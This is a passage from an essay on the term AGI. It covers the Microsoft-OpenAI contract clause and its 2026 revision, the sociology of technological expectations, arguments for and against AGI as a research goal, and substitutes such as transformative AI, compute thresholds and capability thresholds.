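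In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI could no longer decide for itself that it had reached AGI, and that an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim (Microsoft, 2025). In the announcement, Microsoft did not name the panel's members or the standard they would use. Those choices could have decided the outcome. In February 2026, a panel that reasoned like Chen and colleagues would have verified AGI, while one that reasoned like Quattrociocchi and colleagues would have refused.

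Nobody ever used the panel. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) published new terms, under which its payments to Microsoft no longer depend on its technological progress. The table compares these terms with those of October 2025.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, even after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to secret research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 if that comes first | Being wound down, except for what Microsoft needs to sell products |
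| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |
| Other cloud companies | Microsoft's cloud has exclusive rights to OpenAI's API until AGI | Free to sell OpenAI's products, which normally launch on Microsoft's cloud |

The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position as saying the company "gave up exclusivity in return for certainty". OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 per cent of its sales, up to a total that The Information put at $38 billion, a figure Reuters could not confirm. If that figure is right, OpenAI will reach the limit after $190 billion in sales. Accountants can check whether it has done so without judging whether its AI is intelligent.

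When OpenAI launched Astra in September, a journalist asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Days earlier, Altman had reportedly called it at best "an irrelevant marketing term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

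OpenAI could have offered some evidence under its charter. Its GDPval test consists of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations, but Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that the launch materials didn't include a result. Under the October terms, experts would have reviewed a formal declaration of AGI. An announcement now has no consequences under the contract, so OpenAI can make one without having to prove it.

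### How a promise directs money and work

The history of the clause is an example of a pattern sociologists have studied in other technologies, in which expectations about a technology's future also influence its development. Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente describe this pattern in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006). A shared expectation attracts investors, guides researchers' choice of problems, and gives organisations with different interests a reason to cooperate.

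Van Lente had earlier described how a promise turns into an obligation. Someone claims that a technology will be possible. Funders who accept the claim set money aside, and researchers describe their projects in its terms to get funded. The researchers then have to deliver progress toward the promised technology. Competitors join to avoid being left behind, which makes the original claim look more credible. The usual example is Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular rate. Chip companies planned their research around the forecast because they expected their rivals to do the same, and this helped the forecast come true.

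OpenAI's early history fits this description. In 2019 it had almost nothing to sell, and it said building a product would mean changing its focus. Microsoft still invested $1 billion. By October 2025, OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Data centres, chips and jobs now depend on continued progress, even if people disagree about when the goal is reached.

It is harder to say how much of today's investment the label attracts. Musser writes that the term AGI has "steered trillions of dollars in investment". Some of that money would surely have come anyway, because companies now sell AI products to millions of customers. The early investments are better evidence that the promise of AGI attracted money, since there were hardly any products to explain them.

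Expectations can also do damage when a technology fails to meet them. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government that AI had not lived up to its researchers' claims, and the government cut its support for most of the field. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, people thought you were "a nutcase" if you talked about building real thinking machines. For those who still wanted to build them, "AGI" was partly a new name for what Simon had promised in 1965.

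The words can influence the public as well as investors. In two experiments, with 397 and 622 people, Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) varied the name given to automated decision-making systems, using terms such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The term changed how complex people thought the systems were and, in some cases, how much they trusted them. The experiments didn't include "AGI", so they don't show what people expect when a company announces it. But "AGI", which many people associate with consciousness, may well also affect how they see a system.

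### Whether AGI should be the goal

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as the "north-star goal" of their field. They identified six traps that the term makes worse. The most obvious is an illusion of consensus, in which people seem to share a goal because they use the same word for it. OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, both used the term for years but still needed a profit threshold, and later a panel, to settle what it meant in their agreement.

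Another trap is what the paper calls "generality debt". A team that promises a system for everything can put off deciding what the system is for, whom it should serve and how to tell whether it works. Developers building a program to read X-rays for a hospital have to ask which diseases matter and which mistakes are worst. If they promise AGI instead, they can postpone those questions, but somebody will still have to answer them.

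The remaining traps concern how researchers choose and pursue their goals. Vague goals encourage bad science, because an experiment can't test a claim that nobody has defined. Talk of general intelligence can make choices about values look purely technical. A goal may also win through what the paper calls a "goal lottery", by attracting money at the right moment rather than by being the best. And when a small group sets the goal, excluding everyone else can come to seem normal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend more specific and more varied goals, and a larger role for other disciplines and communities.

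Much of this is persuasive, but some of the traps don't depend on the label. AI companies would still compete for investment if they called their goal "advanced software", and researchers also run bad experiments in fields with very precise goals. The paper says only that talk of AGI aggravates these problems. The size of that effect is hard to measure because we can't observe the same field without the term.

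The case for keeping AGI as a goal is that a vague aim can bring people together before anyone knows enough to make it precise. The phrase "curing cancer" has helped organise research and raise money for decades, even though cancer is many diseases and no single result would count as the cure. Sociologists of science use "boundary object" for something that different groups share but interpret differently. AGI served as one for the small community around Goertzel and Legg, whose members disagreed about methods but all wanted to study broad abilities when most of the field studied narrow ones.

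A vague aim can also help people prepare, so the lack of an agreed definition is a poor reason to do nothing. Bitkom wants Germany to plan for AGI, and a labour ministry that takes this advice needs to consider what to do if machines become able to do most office work. It can plan retraining or changes to unemployment insurance without deciding whether "most" means 60 or 90 per cent.

Both sides are right about different uses of the word. AGI works tolerably well as a name for a research direction or a topic for a meeting, but it works badly when money or legal duties depend on whether someone has reached it, as OpenAI and Microsoft discovered. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues have the strongest case when researchers need a goal to help them decide what to do next, because "make it more general" hardly narrows the options.

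### Substitutes for the label

Several people have proposed replacements. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. His colleague Ajeya Cotra later made this more precise by requiring AI that could speed up world economic growth tenfold, a change economists could measure. If the economy now grows by 3 per cent a year, it would have to grow by 30 per cent, doubling in less than three years instead of about 23.

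The term "transformative AI" is defined by a system's effect on society rather than its abilities. A collection of narrow systems could transform the economy even if none of them were general, and a machine with every human ability might not if governments restricted its use. This makes the term useful to people concerned mainly with social effects. But growth statistics would show the change only after it had happened, so a regulator who waited for them would act too late.

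Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In a 2024 essay he described a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work by itself for days or weeks, and can use a computer as a remote worker does. Its developers can run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. We can easily time the system, count the copies and assign a week-long project, but it is much harder to check whether the system is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner". "Most relevant fields" also has the same problem as the "most" in OpenAI's charter. The system doesn't need a body, although it can control existing robots and laboratory equipment.

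Thresholds for single capabilities don't need words like "most". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels for abilities that could cause severe harm. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Experts can test this, and the company can decide in advance which precautions each level requires. A threshold of this kind would have been far more useful in a contract than AGI, because both sides could have agreed on the test before signing.

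These thresholds cover only dangers their designers thought of. A model could stay below every level and still take over most office work, because that isn't one of the listed dangers. It might also combine several modest abilities into a dangerous one.

Legislators have mostly avoided AGI as a legal category. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told TRT World that it is "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits all the definitions. The European Union's AI Act instead regulates "general-purpose AI models", and presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Developers can work out this number before training begins, which they can't do with the other substitutes for AGI.

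But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Better methods can produce the same abilities with less computing, and software added after training can greatly change a model's results, as the choice of harness did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

None of these substitutes sets a standard for how quickly a system learns, which ARC Prize makes central to its definition of AGI. The omission matters most for the capability thresholds. Testers usually examine a model before its release and assume its abilities will stay roughly the same. If a system can learn a new skill on the job from a manual and a few attempts, it might test below the threshold before release and cross it a few months later. To rely on such a threshold, testers would have to measure how fast the system learns or keep testing it for as long as people use it.
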